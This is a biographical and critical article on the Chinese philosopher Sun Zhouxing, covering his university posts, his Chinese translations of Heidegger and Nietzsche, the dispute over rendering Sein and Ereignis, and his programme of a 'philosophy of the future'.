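# Sun Zhouxing: translator of Heidegger and Nietzsche and advocate of a "philosophy of the future"

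## Education, university posts and honours

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher who works on German philosophy, art and technology. He became known for translating Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), who both held that the main tradition of Western philosophy had come to an end, and he has edited large Chinese editions of both men's works. More recently he has called for a "philosophy of the future" (未来哲学), which he considers necessary now that technology, rather than nature or tradition, shapes human life. He was a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai for years and is now at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he directs the university library and heads an Institute for Future Philosophy.

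### Studies

Sun was in his second year at university in 1981, as he mentioned in *来自哲学与艺术的思考* ("Reflections from philosophy and art"), an interview with Su Manyi (苏蔓薏, 2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He must therefore have started in 1979 or 1980, soon after China brought back the national university entrance examination in 1977.

He later took a doctorate. His Zhejiang University staff profile lists the degree, but its biography field is blank, so it gives no subject for his first degree, no university, supervisor or year for the doctorate, and nothing on his early posts or any study in Germany. *Interpreting Heidegger in China* (Wang and Wang, 2026) traces to his dissertation his long interest in twofoldness, his term for thinking that holds two sides together without reducing either to the other. Hongjian Wang, who co-wrote the article, works in Sun's own school at Zhejiang,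 so it is a good source on what Sun thinks but a less detached one on how much he matters.

Sun's working ties to German universities are easier to trace than his training. The Free University of Berlin hosts the German text of his lecture *Sein und Transzendenz* ("Being and transcendence"), on the difference between European and Chinese philosophy. He signed it as professor of philosophy at Tongji. The lecture also appears in a German collection of his essays. In its description of that book, the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln says he teaches at Zhejiang.

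### Tongji University

Sun helped to build up philosophy at Tongji, a university known mainly for engineering and architecture, and headed its postdoctoral station in the subject. A Chinese university needs official approval in each discipline before it can take on postdoctoral researchers, and the approved unit is called a "mobile station" (博士后流动站). Tongji's philosophers got theirs in 2012, according to the university's recruitment notice *同济大学哲学一级学科博士后流动站* ("Postdoctoral station in philosophy at Tongji University"). Sun's two deputies were Xu Weixiang, a supervisor in European Christian philosophy, and Wan Shuyuan, a supervisor in aesthetics.

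By the time of the notice, philosophy at Tongji had 25 doctoral supervisors, more than half of whom had studied or worked abroad. It had four official branches: foreign (mostly European) philosophy, aesthetics, Chinese philosophy and religious studies. Tongji University called foreign philosophy the department's traditional strength, with the other three catching up. German philosophy was listed first among the specialities. Sun was one of seven supervisors in German, French and political philosophy, and he also supervised in aesthetics, which fits his later habit of treating art and technology together.

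The notice was meant to attract applicants, so its praise of the "famous scholars" in charge is less reliable than its staff numbers. It lists Chen Jiaqi with Sun at the head of the team, so the strength in German philosophy was not Sun's work alone. It does not give the year Sun came to Tongji or any other office he held there.

The one honour that a university confirms is the "Charming Chinese" award from the magazine *Southern People Weekly*. Sun received it with 11 other people at a ceremony in Beijing on 1 December 2018, according to Tongji University's *Professor of Tongji Won Southern People Weekly’s 2018 Charming Chinese Award* (2018). The magazine had given the award since 2005, choosing people from sport, film, business and scholarship for their current influence and social responsibility. The award is therefore better evidence of Sun's public standing than of what fellow specialists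 thought of him.

The organisers gave as their reasons Sun's six years as editor-in-chief of a 30-volume Chinese edition of Heidegger, published in June 2018, and the influence of his way of translating Heidegger on Chinese academics since the 1990s. They also credited him with having "safeguarded academic freedom with rules". This sounds like praise for an administrator, but Tongji University identifies him only as a professor in its School of Humanities.

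In 2018, Sun founded an art space with Tang Chunshan, the chairman of ATLATL, a biotechnology incubator in the Zhangjiang district of Shanghai. They set it up on the incubator's premises so that artists and philosophers would meet where scientists worked. The space's name, Benyou (本有), is Sun's Chinese rendering of *Ereignis*, the later Heidegger's word for the event in which being and humans come to belong to each other.

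### The move to Zhejiang University

Sun changed universities between March 2021 and September 2022. Jiang Haofeng (姜浩峰) called him a distinguished professor (特聘教授) at Tongji in *技术与未来是一道哲学难题* ("Technology and the future are a philosophical problem"), a review of Sun's book *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* that the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly* ran in March 2021. His Zhejiang University profile, last updated on 7 September 2022, lists him as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the School of Philosophy. The later date is firmer, since a reviewer can easily copy an outdated title from a book jacket.

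He has since taken on two more posts in Hangzhou. Sun, Li and Wang (2026) identify him as director of the Zhejiang University Library and head of the Institute for Future Philosophy in *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* ("Sun Zhouxing: what is AI's last remainder?"), a July 2026 newspaper item on his keynote about humans and AI technology at a philosophy conference at Fudan University in Shanghai. The institute is named after his own programme, which suggests that Zhejiang hired him for more than his translations. He still makes appearances in Shanghai, where Su interviewed him in a Tongji building in November 2026 for an exhibition at the incubator. Su introduced him only by his post at the Zhejiang institute.

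### Nietzsche and Heidegger

The two philosophers behind this career need some introduction, since nearly everything Sun has written starts from one or the other.

Nietzsche trained as a classical scholar and took a chair at Basel at 24. He resigned ten years later because of ill health, and wrote most of his books between then and his mental collapse in 1889. He thought that Europe's highest values were losing their authority. Christian morality, and the Platonic belief behind it in a true world beyond the changing one, had given people a purpose for their lives and their suffering. But Christians had also learned to value truthfulness, and eventually truthful people could no longer believe in the God that this morality depended on. Nietzsche summed this up as "God is dead." He called the resulting condition nihilism, in which the old values no longer bind anyone and life seems to have no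 given meaning.

In his notebooks of 1887, Nietzsche distinguished two responses to that loss. Passive nihilism is an exhausted retreat into whatever soothes or numbs. In active nihilism, someone has outgrown the old goals and is strong enough to break them up and create new ones. His best-known test of such strength is the eternal recurrence, the thought that one's life will repeat endlessly in every detail. A person who could welcome that would need no purpose outside life to justify it.

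Heidegger, a generation and a half younger, taught for most of his career at Freiburg, where he joined the Nazi Party and served as rector in 1933–34. His central question concerns being (*Sein*, in Chinese 存在). A hammer, a number and a person all *are*, but their being is not another thing alongside them. Heidegger asked what this being means. He believed that philosophers since Plato had kept overlooking the question. In his view, they asked what things are and then explained them all by some highest or underlying ground, such as Plato's Forms, the God of the theologians or the thinking subject of Descartes. Heidegger called this tradition metaphysics. He used the word for far more than one branch of philosophy, because he thought that the sciences and modern technology grew out of the same habit.

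In his first major book, *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger approached the question of being through the human being, for whom its own life is always an issue and who has to live it knowing that it will end. Many readers took this as philosophy of existence, which starts from how an individual life is lived rather than from what kind of thing a human is. Sun also considers Heidegger a philosopher of existence. Wang and Wang link Sun's view to Heidegger's two-volume *Nietzsche*, which Sun translated. In it, Heidegger finds two lines running through Western metaphysics, one centred on essence (what a thing is) and the other on existence (that it is). Heidegger claimed to have moved beyond both, but Wang and Wang argue that his thought is plainly closer to the line of existence. They also warn that a philosophy of existence can narrow into an extreme subjectivism that leaves only the individual's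 own standpoint.

Heidegger took the word nihilism from Nietzsche and used it to criticize him. Nietzsche thought that the old values had failed and that a stronger, more inventive humanity had to create new ones. Heidegger replied that treating everything as a matter of values, which a will sets up and takes down, is itself the last stage of metaphysics. He understood nihilism as the forgetting of being, which reaches its peak in the age of technology, when people come to see rivers, forests and finally one another as stock to be used. If Heidegger is right, Nietzsche's remedy will make nihilism worse because it calls for more willing and making, and people have to learn a different, more receptive way of thinking. Sun draws on both men, so his own work contains the same tension.

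### Why Chinese readers took them up

Wang and Wang count Sun in the first generation of Heidegger scholars in China, who began work in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because the universities had reopened to this kind of study. *让哲学说汉语与“从中国来的哲学”的可能性* ("Making philosophy speak Chinese, and the possibility of a 'philosophy from China'") records a conversation between Wang Qingjie (王庆节), who later helped edit the 30-volume Heidegger with Sun, and Cao Qingchun (曹青春), a lecturer at Shanghai University. In it, Wang Qingjie describes his own path into philosophy. He began learning German at about the age of nine at a foreign-language school in Nanjing. Just after the Cultural Revolution, his work unit sent him to a theory course for workers, peasants and soldiers. The first real work of philosophy he read was the first volume of Marx's *Capital*, and he chose philosophy as his subject when he sat the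 1977 entrance examination. He later helped translate *Being and Time*.

Liu Senlin offered a historical reason why so many of these readers chose Heidegger over Kant or the logicians, a choice that opportunity does not explain. Introducing a set of papers on Marx, Nietzsche and nihilism in the journal *Modern Philosophy* in 2014, Liu argued that any large country with a deep tradition must face nihilism when it modernises late and under outside pressure. Such a country has to ask whether modern Western civilisation inherently ends in nihilism, and whether the country itself can develop differently. Germans raised the question first, followed by Russians and, at the start of the twentieth century, Chinese thinkers. On this view, Nietzsche and Heidegger were writing from inside a predicament that China came to share, and interest in them was bound to return once China began to modernise rapidly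 after 1978.

Liu also suggested, adding "if one can say so", that Heidegger and the political philosopher Leo Strauss had influenced Chinese philosophy more than any other thinkers since the reforms began. Both men charged that Marx's historical materialism was itself nihilistic, an awkward claim in a country whose official philosophy is Marxism. Hao Yichun (郝亿春) addressed the charge directly in one of the papers in the set, *马克思哲学之为“虚无主义”的来龙去脉* ("How Marx's philosophy came to count as 'nihilism'", 2014). Hao argued that Heidegger's verdict depends on his own way of dividing metaphysics into essence and existence, and that Marx is better judged as a philosopher of practice. But this defence leaves Marx open to Strauss's complaint, because Strauss objected to Marx putting productive labour at the centre of practice, where Aristotle had put ethical and political life. Chinese philosophers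 therefore read Heidegger both as a foreign classic and as a critic of the philosophy they had grown up with.

The other common explanation is based on Chinese tradition. Heidegger took an interest in the early Daoist sage Laozi, and many readers have seen similarities between them. Zhang Xianglong, whom Wang and Wang name alongside Sun as the other leading figure of the generation, built his work on these similarities. His first major book compared Heidegger's thought with the Chinese idea of *tian dao*, the way of heaven, which Zhang interpreted as an event (*Ereignis*) rather than an ultimate reality behind the world. He then turned from Daoism to Confucianism and developed a philosophy of the family based on the bond between parents and children. He noted that Heidegger had also written about "home", but had meant the home of being, which has no parents or children in it.

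Sun turned instead to the present. He sees the crisis of modernity as nihilism combined with the dominance of technology, and thinks it is especially urgent in China. Yet he does not reject the argument from tradition. In a 2019 book he wrote that Heidegger and traditional Chinese thought both resist the Western preference for logic, argument and formalisation. Wang and Wang conclude that Zhang's and Sun's approaches complement each other, which is fair as far as their shared opponents go. But Zhang looked for help to the family and a revived Confucianism, while Sun puts his hopes in individuals and what they can still create.

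## Translating Heidegger and Nietzsche into Chinese

Much of Heidegger's later work reached Chinese readers through Sun's translations. In 1996 Sun edited a two-volume selection of Heidegger's writings for the Shanghai publisher Sanlian. He then published translations of whole books, including *Off the Beaten Track* (1997) with Shanghai Translation Publishing House and, with the Commercial Press in Beijing, *On the Way to Language* (1997), *Pathmarks* (2000), the two-volume *Nietzsche* (2002) and *Contributions to Philosophy* (2012). Most of these texts date from the 1930s or later, when Heidegger based his arguments on the roots of German words and the resemblances between them. Chen Jiaying and Wang Qingjie, rather than Sun, translated *Being and Time*, and Wang's teacher Xiong Wei, who had attended Heidegger's classes at Freiburg in the 1930s, checked their version.

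The Commercial Press published the 30-volume edition in 2018, with Sun and Wang Qingjie as chief editors. Sun worked on it for six years, so he would have started in 2012 if his work ended with publication. In December 2012 the Chinese University of Hong Kong held a two-day workshop on studying and translating Heidegger's main works. Its 18 participants came from the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and included Sun, Wang, Chen Jiaying, and Chen Xiaowen of the Commercial Press. Several of them had disagreed for years about how to translate Heidegger's most basic terms.

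Sun translated Nietzsche later, also mostly for the Commercial Press. He began with the late notebooks (*The Will to Power*, two volumes, 2007), which he translated in the order Nietzsche wrote them. They include the 1887 notes on active and passive nihilism. *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* followed in 2009 and *The Birth of Tragedy* in 2012. He is also general editor of the press's Chinese edition of Nietzsche's complete works, based on the critical German text by Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari.

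German specialists took notice of Sun's work. *Heidegger und das ostasiatische Denken* ("Heidegger and East Asian thought"; Denker, Kadowaki et al. 2013), the seventh volume of the yearbook *Heidegger-Jahrbuch*, lists him on its scientific advisory board. The board had more than 50 members, so membership was a form of recognition rather than a job. Two other members, Chen Xiaowen and Jin Xiping, worked in China. The volume's essay on Chinese philosophy is by Zhang Xianglong, not Sun.

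In mainland China, translating a classic counts as research. Wang Qingjie, who has also taught in the United States and Hong Kong, observed in 2019 that universities elsewhere treat it as technical work. He compared translators to miners, who bring up the ore that other scholars work with. The material translators supply is mostly vocabulary. For example, the Chinese word for "logic", 逻辑 (*luoji*), imitates the sound of the foreign word. Yan Fu introduced it but dropped it for 名学, "the study of names", before Zhang Shizhao revived it. Wang thinks that such a foreign-looking word can be an advantage, because nothing in the reader's own language interferes with it. Words that come close to familiar Chinese ones cause more trouble, including the two terms that have most occupied Sun, *Sein* and *Ereignis*.

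### 存在 or 是

German can turn a verb into a noun by giving it an article and a capital letter, so *sein* (to be) becomes *das Sein* (being). In Greek, the noun *on* is likewise a form of the verb *einai*. Chinese words do not change form. The everyday word for "is", 是 (*shi*), links a subject to a description, while 存在 (*cunzai*) is used to say that something exists. For most of the twentieth century, translators also used 存在 for the noun *Sein*, and called ontology, the study of being, 存在论 or 存在学. Then a group of scholars proposed 是 for both noun and verb, which turned ontology into 是论, "the theory of *is*".

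Sun argued against the "是 school" in *Sein und Transzendenz*, a lecture he gave in Berlin on 11 July 2011. He said he had tried to stay out of the debate, which he found somewhat hollow, but that others had already classed him as an opponent of the school. He called his position the "存在–是 school" because it uses 存在 for the noun and 是 for the verb, and he thought it was by then in the minority.

Sun held that a translated term should match the original, at least in meaning and with the help of explanation, and should also make sense in sentences in the translator's own language. He tested 是 as a translation of "being" by putting it into famous sentences. Kant's "Being is obviously not a real predicate" becomes 是不是一个实在的谓词. But 是不是 is how Chinese speakers ask "is it or isn't it?", so Kant's denial reads as a question. "Being is" becomes 是是, roughly "is is". Descartes's "I think, therefore I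 am" becomes 我思故我是. Sun found this passable as Chinese but unhelpful to the reader, since Descartes was trying to derive the being of the thinking self.

Sun's deeper argument is that using 是 for both *einai* and *on* would not achieve the proposal's purpose, which is to show Chinese readers the grammatical connection between the two words. Greek shows that connection through the endings of the conjugated verb and the declined noun, which let a reader trace one form to the other. In Chinese the reader would see the same character twice, so there is not even a "between" for a connection to cross, Sun said. He also asked why Chinese had to make do with one word when even Greek has two.

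He also answered three general arguments for translating *Being* as 是, which he took from Yang Xuegong's survey of the debate. The first is that *Being* is the most general concept, so it needs the most general Chinese word. Sun asked why 存在 should be any less general than a noun invented for the purpose. The second is that the verb "to be" is basic to the structure of Indo-European languages, so its translation should play a similar part in the sentence. Sun replied that nobody objects to 是 for the verb, but that this does not settle how to translate the noun. The third is that 是 sounds strange as a noun, and so shows how far apart Chinese and Western philosophy are. Sun replied that 是 is a poor way to show this, because it erases the difference between two words.

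The best case for translating *Sein* as 是 had appeared a few months earlier in Wang Lu's (王路, 2010) *一脉相承的“是”* ("An unbroken line of 'is'"). Wang Lu, a philosopher at Tsinghua University, went through the opening section of *Being and Time* in Chinese, first with 存在 and then with 是. He was criticising Chen Jiaying and Wang Qingjie's translation, but the argument applies equally to Sun's choice. Heidegger writes in that section that we use *Sein* in all knowledge and every statement, and that everyone understands it. His examples are "The sky *is* blue" and "I *am* happy", with the verbs stressed. In German, *ist* and *bin* are visibly forms of *Sein*. The Chinese reader is told that everyone constantly uses 存在, but neither example contains it.

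Wang Lu found the same fault in the passage on definition. Heidegger cites Pascal's remark that no one can define being without absurdity, because every definition begins with "it is" and so uses the word being defined. This circularity is clear in Chinese if "being" is translated as 是, but not if it is translated as 存在, since "存在 is such and such" does not repeat the word. The translators evidently noticed the problem, because they wrote 存在（是） at these points. Wang Lu would retitle the book 是与时. He also rejected the charge that this reading forces logic onto Heidegger, arguing from the ordinary use of the verb "to be".

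Sun's argument about grammar does not refute this, because Wang Lu only needs the word in Heidegger's claim to occur in Heidegger's examples too, not two inflected forms. Sun's comic sentences are also less damaging than they first look. Wang Lu avoids 是是 by using the more literary 乃是 for the verb, and when he discusses Kant's thesis he puts quotation marks around the noun so that the thesis no longer reads as a question. But these fixes work better in writing than in speech, and a translator has to keep them up for hundreds of pages.

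Wang Lu's case also has a weak point, which he acknowledged. Chinese speakers can say 天蓝 ("sky blue") without 是, so not every Chinese statement uses the word. He replied that the task is to understand Heidegger, who stressed the verb. But that reply supports Sun's view that no Chinese word is equivalent to *Sein*, and that a translator has to choose which part of its meaning to lose. 存在 lacks the tie to ordinary sentences, while 是 lacks the plain sense that something exists, which matters to Sun, who reads Heidegger as a philosopher of existence.

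Neither 是 nor 存在 has become the settled translation of *Sein*. Wang Lu thought in 2010 that 是 was gradually gaining acceptance, and Sun agreed. Yet 存在 is still in the title of the standard Chinese *Being and Time*, and in 2019 Wang Qingjie counted *Sein* among the terms still in dispute. He thinks a language absorbs a term through repeated argument over it, so he did not regard the continuing dispute as a failure.

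### Transcendence, and what Chinese can express

The second half of the Berlin lecture is about a related group of words, "transcendental", "transcendent" and "transcendence". Kant used "transcendental" for whatever comes before experience and makes it possible, and "transcendent" for whatever lies beyond all possible experience, such as God. The established Chinese terms are 先验 ("prior to experience") and 超验 ("beyond experience"), with 超越 ("going beyond") for the noun "transcendence". Wang Bingwen, who translated Edmund Husserl, and Ni Liangkang, who was at the Hong Kong workshop with Sun, preferred 超越论的 for "transcendental", which shows that the word is related to "transcendence". Wang Bingwen argued that Husserl's term refers to an attitude that goes beyond our natural way of thinking. Ni argued that Kant's term also covers the self's reflection on itself.

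Sun objected that both men treat the transcendental as a matter of knowledge alone. Kant wrote that the conditions that make experience possible also make the *objects* of experience possible, which is a claim about what there is. Sun followed Heidegger in finding two questions in Western metaphysics: what things have in common, their essence, which leads to ontology, and what the divine is, which leads to theology. Answering either question means finding something, A, that determines something else, B, without B being able to affect A. The relation is transcendental if A comes before B only as its formal condition, and transcendent if A stands above B in rank and governs it. Separate Chinese words keep the two relations distinct, and Sun thought that 超越论的 blurs them.

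In both disputes, Sun wants the Chinese translations to show that certain Western words differ in meaning, while his opponents want them to show that the words are related. His approach also suits the twofoldness he has pursued since his dissertation, because twofoldness needs two terms that stay distinct. Heidegger links the subjects of the two disputes in *Being and Time*, where he calls being the *transcendens* pure and simple.

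Sun then claimed, more broadly, that European ontology grew out of European grammar. He drew on Zhang Dongsun, a twentieth-century philosopher who had argued that Chinese does not clearly separate subject from predicate because it has no inflection. Zhang concluded that this was why Chinese thinkers had never developed the idea of a substance underlying its properties, or the kind of proposition that logic requires. On theology, Sun relied on the American scholar Roger Ames, who contrasts European "transcendent" thinking with Chinese relational thinking. If both are right, Chinese lacks the forms needed for ontology and the transcendence needed for theology. Sun compared trying to express either in Chinese to pulling oneself up to heaven by one's own hair.

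Sun himself raised the objections that China has adopted Western geometry, logic and computing, and that it has a large Christian population with its own translations of the scriptures. He granted both points and said that modern Chinese had become "lightly formalised", but maintained that its basic character had not changed. He did not say what would count as a basic change, so it is hard to see what evidence could refute him. He also acknowledged that linguists had challenged nearly all of Zhang's points. His claim about grammar is therefore much weaker than his case about particular words, which does not depend on it.

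The Japanese philosopher Ryōsuke Ōhashi, in his preface to the yearbook volume that Denker and colleagues edited, starts from the same contrast in grammar but sees the problem in European languages. He argues that speakers who build sentences from subject and predicate are tempted to treat the subject as a substance. Even the question "What is being?" turns being into one more thing, which Ōhashi calls fatal for what Heidegger was trying to ask. On that view, a language with looser grammar might suit Heidegger well. Sun has come close to this view, since he thinks that Heidegger and traditional Chinese thought both resist formalisation.

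Sun still saw a role for translators despite the wide gap he described in the lecture. Ames had concluded that "Chinese philosophy" and "Chinese theology" are misconceived, and wanted to hold translators to linguistic limits that would prevent violent renderings. Sun found this warning useful but too strict. He said that translators are mediators and must handle words with care because every translation helps make two languages more alike. In a multicultural age, he considered it more important to establish the differences than to communicate across them.

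### *Ereignis*

In ordinary German, *Ereignis* means "event", but Heidegger heard two more words in it. In the translator's note *SICH EREIGNEN*, Lovitt identifies them as *eignen*, to be one's own or to belong, and the archaic *eräugnen*, to bring before the eyes. A full translation would need to convey happening, owning and showing at once. Heidegger called the word "as little translatable" as the Greek *logos* and the Chinese *Tao*. Emad and Maly quote this remark in *EREIGNIS* when explaining their English version of *Contributions to Philosophy*.

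In his translations of the 1990s, Sun rendered *Ereignis* as 大道, "the great Way". Heidegger's own comparison of the word with the *Tao* (道) supports this choice, and 大道 conveys how important the word is in his late work. But Chinese readers will think of Laozi before they read any Heidegger, and 大道 suggests neither an event nor ownership. Heidegger also mentioned the *Tao* as another word that cannot be translated, which is a reason not to use it as a translation.

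Sun reconsidered the translation in a 2005 essay with both renderings in its title, 大道與本有. In Taiwan, Xie Qinglong (謝青龍) cites the essay on the turn in Heidegger's thought in *論存在的時間性與空間性* ("On the temporality and spatiality of being"). Sun's translation of *Contributions*, published in 2012, has the subtitle 从本有而来, "from 本有". 本 means "root" or "original" and 有 means "to have" or "there is", so the compound conveys belonging and drops the Daoist associations, but it also loses the senses of happening and showing.

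The second character, 有, has a further drawback. Zou Shipeng (邹诗鹏, 2016), in *海德格尔的 Ereignis*, argues that Heidegger replaced "being" with *Ereignis* to stop being from turning into something that is simply there, a process Zou calls 有化. If so, a translation that contains 有 brings back what Heidegger wanted to leave behind. Ding Yun (丁耘) of Fudan University had raised a similar doubt in a 2012 outline on the key terms of the *Contributions*. Ding grouped 本有 with the Chinese words for being and asked whether Heidegger's problem might instead lie between 生 (coming to life) and 成 (coming to completion). He suggested 自成, "self-completing", among other possibilities.

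The remaining candidates make different sacrifices:

- 事件 is the ordinary word for "event". It is the easiest to read, but it loses the sense of ownership and suggests one occurrence among many, whereas Heidegger insisted that *Ereignis* has no plural.
- 自然, literally "so of itself", is the choice of Chan (2004), in *The Taoist Tzu-jan and Heideggerian Er-eignis*, who argues that Daoism played a key part in the turn in Heidegger's thought. The word conveys something unfolding unforced, but in modern Chinese it usually means "nature".
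- 自在起来 is Wang Qingjie's proposal, which Renmin University of China renders in English as "Self-Subsistent Arising". Wang pairs it with 亲临存在 for *Dasein*, Heidegger's term for the human being. In an abstract on the two terms, he calls them two angles on a single question, and the shared character 在 makes the link visible. The phrase keeps the movement of the German but is awkward to use as a noun.

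A Chinese version of Nelson's (2015) article on the unfinished *Being and Time* uses Sun's 本有 without comment. Zou instead keeps the German word in his Chinese text, as does Chen Jiaying in an abstract on Heidegger's idea of a thinking still to come. Emad and Maly considered doing the same in English but decided that it would not avoid the problem of translation, because a foreign word left in the text needs an explanation, and the explanation is already a translation.

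## From Heidegger scholarship to a philosophy of the future

Sun's own philosophy began as an interpretation of Heidegger. In 2004 he published "Essence and Existence: The Existential Route in Western Metaphysics" in the journal *Chinese Social Sciences*. The article deals with two lines of thought that Heidegger identified in that tradition in his *Nietzsche*, which Sun had published in Chinese two years earlier.

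The two lines start in Greece. If asked what Socrates is, Plato would name the form of the human being, which Socrates shares with other people. Aristotle's *Categories* treats individuals, such as this man or this horse, as primary. Heidegger traced both lines, one concerned with *what* a thing is and the other with *that* it is, through medieval and modern philosophy to Nietzsche. He read the will to power as Nietzsche's account of what things are, and the eternal recurrence as the account of how they exist.

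Sun places Heidegger on the line of existence, but this does not take Heidegger out of metaphysics. In his 2011 Berlin lecture, Sun put the philosophy of existence on the same line as theology, and said that this line and the line of essence are both doctrines of transcendence. The pairing with theology suits Kierkegaard, an early philosopher of existence who described the individual as standing alone before God, better than it suits Nietzsche and Sartre, who were atheists. If both lines belong to metaphysics, Heidegger cannot have escaped it just by preferring one. Sun therefore looked for what was new in how Heidegger thought, as well as in what he thought about.

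### Thinking without inference

In the title of another article, from 2010, Sun asked whether non-inferential thought can still be called philosophy. An inference leads from premises to a conclusion that anyone who accepts the premises must also accept. Philosophers since the Greeks have relied on inference to distinguish their work from poetry and prophecy. According to Wang and Wang, Sun believes that Heidegger looked for ways to think and write without inference or argument, and found three: existential reflection, poetic thinking and divine thinking.

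Existential reflection starts from a person's own life. A footnote in *Being and Time* refers to Tolstoy's story *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*. Ivan learned at school that Caius is a man, men are mortal, and so Caius is mortal. He has never doubted the syllogism, but when he falls ill he finds that he has never applied it to himself, and no further premise would help him do so. Heidegger developed what he called formal indication for such cases in his early lectures. A formally indicating concept, such as "existence" or "my death", only indicates where to look, and each reader has to supply its content from their own life.

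Heidegger practised poetic thinking in his commentaries on the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. He followed words such as "earth" and "sky" through the poems until the reader heard them differently, and he reached no thesis that could be separated from the poems. Divine thinking is about the holy but does not try to prove that God exists. In 1957 Heidegger remarked that nobody can pray or dance before the God of the philosophers, the first cause in an argument. In *Contributions to Philosophy* he wrote about a "last god" instead, and said that people can only prepare for its passing.

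Many readers divide Heidegger's work at a turn in the 1930s from human existence to being itself. According to Wang and Wang, Sun thinks that the early and late approaches run in parallel and share an aim, a philosophy that is not theoretical. In the 1960s Heidegger said that philosophy had ended by turning into the separate sciences, and he called what was left "thinking". Sun used "post-philosophy" in the subtitle of his article but later returned to the word "philosophy" for his own programme.

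A reader who disagrees with an argument can point to the step that fails, but when a philosopher gives up inference for meditation, it is less clear what a reader who disagrees can point to. Karl Kraatz, a Heidegger scholar in Hangzhou, offers an answer in a book on Heidegger's method. According to its summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, rejecting the scientific method does not mean rejecting rigour, and Heidegger's method is stricter than that of the sciences. This is plausible for existential reflection, because readers can compare Heidegger's descriptions with their own experience.

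The late work is harder to defend in this way. Sun's colleague Hongjian Wang (2025), in *Martin Heidegger*, complains that Heidegger fell into obscure "self-mystification" once he wanted to become a classic himself instead of interpreting the classics. Wang passes on a story that students of the philosopher Joachim Ritter went to Freiburg on their teacher's advice to hear Heidegger and were mostly disappointed. Two of Sun's three ways of thinking, the poetic and the divine, come largely from this later period. Sun's own writing is much more conventional. In the dispute over how to translate *Sein*, he gave reasons, tested examples and answered objections. He can argue without contradiction that argument has limits, but because he argues for non-inferential thinking, his case is open to ordinary criticism.

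### Twofoldness

Wang and Wang consider twofoldness the hidden basis of all three ways of thinking. Heidegger explained the idea through the grammar of participles. "Blossoming", for example, can refer to a thing, the rosebush in blossom, or to what the rosebush is doing. The Greek participle *on* likewise means both "something that is" and "being". Neither meaning can replace the other. A rosebush is not the same as its blossoming, but there is no blossoming without something that blossoms. Heidegger thought that metaphysics had lost this twofoldness by treating being as one more thing.

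In twofoldness, the two sides stay different and the task is to keep both in view, whereas in Hegel's dialectic two opposed sides end up as parts of a higher unity. Sun's doctoral thesis used the idea to interpret Heidegger, but by *The Reasons for an Active Life* (2024) it had become a general method. In that book he calls it "non-identical thinking" or a "differentiated thought strategy" and regards it as indispensable today.

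The method is better at excluding answers than at supplying them. For example, it is a reason not to reduce life to nature or to technology, or to the individual or the community. But two people could accept it and still disagree about how much weight each side should have in a particular decision.

### The German collection

German readers can follow the scholarly part of this development in *Logos, Tao und Ereignis*, a collection of eight essays of about 130 pages. The first two are about the early Heidegger's method, including formal indication. Three more cover the turn in his thought, his commentaries on Hölderlin and his late view of language. The sixth is about the question from the 2010 article, whether non-inferential thinking is still philosophy, and the seventh is the Berlin lecture on being and transcendence.

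The title essay comes last and is about the possibility of a future thinking. According to Akademibokhandeln's description, this is the subject of the whole book, and such thinking has to accept that being is historical, so that what it means for something to *be* changes from one age to another. It also has to draw on the resources of many cultures. If the Greek way of asking about being belongs to one history, then the *logos* of the Greeks and the *Tao* of the Chinese can both contribute to whatever comes next. In Berlin Sun had stressed how badly Greek ontology carries over into Chinese, but he had also told his audience to take stock of what a century of Western learning had done to Chinese language and life, in order to prepare for new thinking.

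Kraatz reviewed the collection in 2025 in the book notices of *Philosophische Rundschau*, a German review journal. The notice brings Sun to the attention of German philosophers who do not read Chinese, but it is weak evidence of wider interest because Kraatz belongs to a small circle around Sun's work. He lives in Hangzhou and is editor-in-chief of *Eksistenz*, which published a review of *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* in 2024 by Zhaonong Wang, his co-author on the article about Sun and Zhang Xianglong. Kraatz also recommended *Martin Heidegger*, the book by Sun's colleague Wang.

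### The trilogy

In his Chinese writings, Sun has gone well beyond commentary. Wang and Wang list three books as his "Trilogy of the Philosophy of the Future": *Prelude to Philosophy of the Future* (2016), *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (2020) and *The Reasons for an Active Life*.

The *Prelude* is about Nietzsche and takes its title from the subtitle of his *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), "prelude to a philosophy of the future". Ludwig Feuerbach had already used the phrase "philosophy of the future" in *Principles of the Philosophy of the Future* (1843), which argued that philosophy should begin with the human being who has a body, senses and needs, and not with Hegel's absolute spirit. Nietzsche called the philosophers to come *Versucher*, which can mean both experimenters and tempters. He classed Kant and Hegel as "philosophical labourers" who had put existing values in order, and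 he expected real philosophers to create new ones.

The subtitle of Sun's book, "Nietzsche and Post-Metaphysics", departs from Heidegger's verdict that Nietzsche was still a metaphysician. Sun treats Nietzsche as a thinker who opened the way out of metaphysics. This reading lets Sun keep Nietzsche's demand for new creation in the rest of the trilogy.

Between the first book and the second, Sun turned to technology. In *Marx's Critique of Technology and the Future Society* (2019), he credited Marx with a pioneering role in the philosophy of modern technology. He was also lecturing often, and joked at a discussion in November 2020 that in recent years he seemed to have caught an "illness" of going around talking everywhere. *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* came out of those talks. *Xinmin Weekly* reported that he chose and revised the 200,000 characters of text himself, and managed it only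 because he was bored at home during the pandemic. A book made this way is unlikely to be part of a system planned in advance, and the three volumes share a set of questions more than a single chain of argument.

### Circular time and concrete space

The second book contains the intended starting point of Sun's philosophy of the future. According to Wang and Wang, this is a change in how people experience time and space. Sun argues that since the middle of the nineteenth century, people have been losing the experience of time as a line and the belief in scientific progress that went with it. He calls what is replacing linear time "circular time" (圆性时间) and pairs it with "concrete space" (实性空间).

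Linear time is a series of identical moments. The past is gone, the future has not arrived, and only the present is real. Abstract space is similarly uniform, an empty container in which every object has coordinates. Newton's physics required both. Linear time also suited the Christian story that runs from the creation to the last judgement, and later the secular belief that each generation knows more and lives better than the one before.

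Sun's first source for circular time is Nietzsche's test of eternal recurrence. Adamson's *Back to the Future* discusses the longer history of this idea, including the belief of some ancient Stoics that everything in the cosmos repeats. Babich notes in *Future Past* that Nietzsche introduced the thought at the end of Book Four of *The Gay Science* (1882) and used that book's last aphorism to open *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*.

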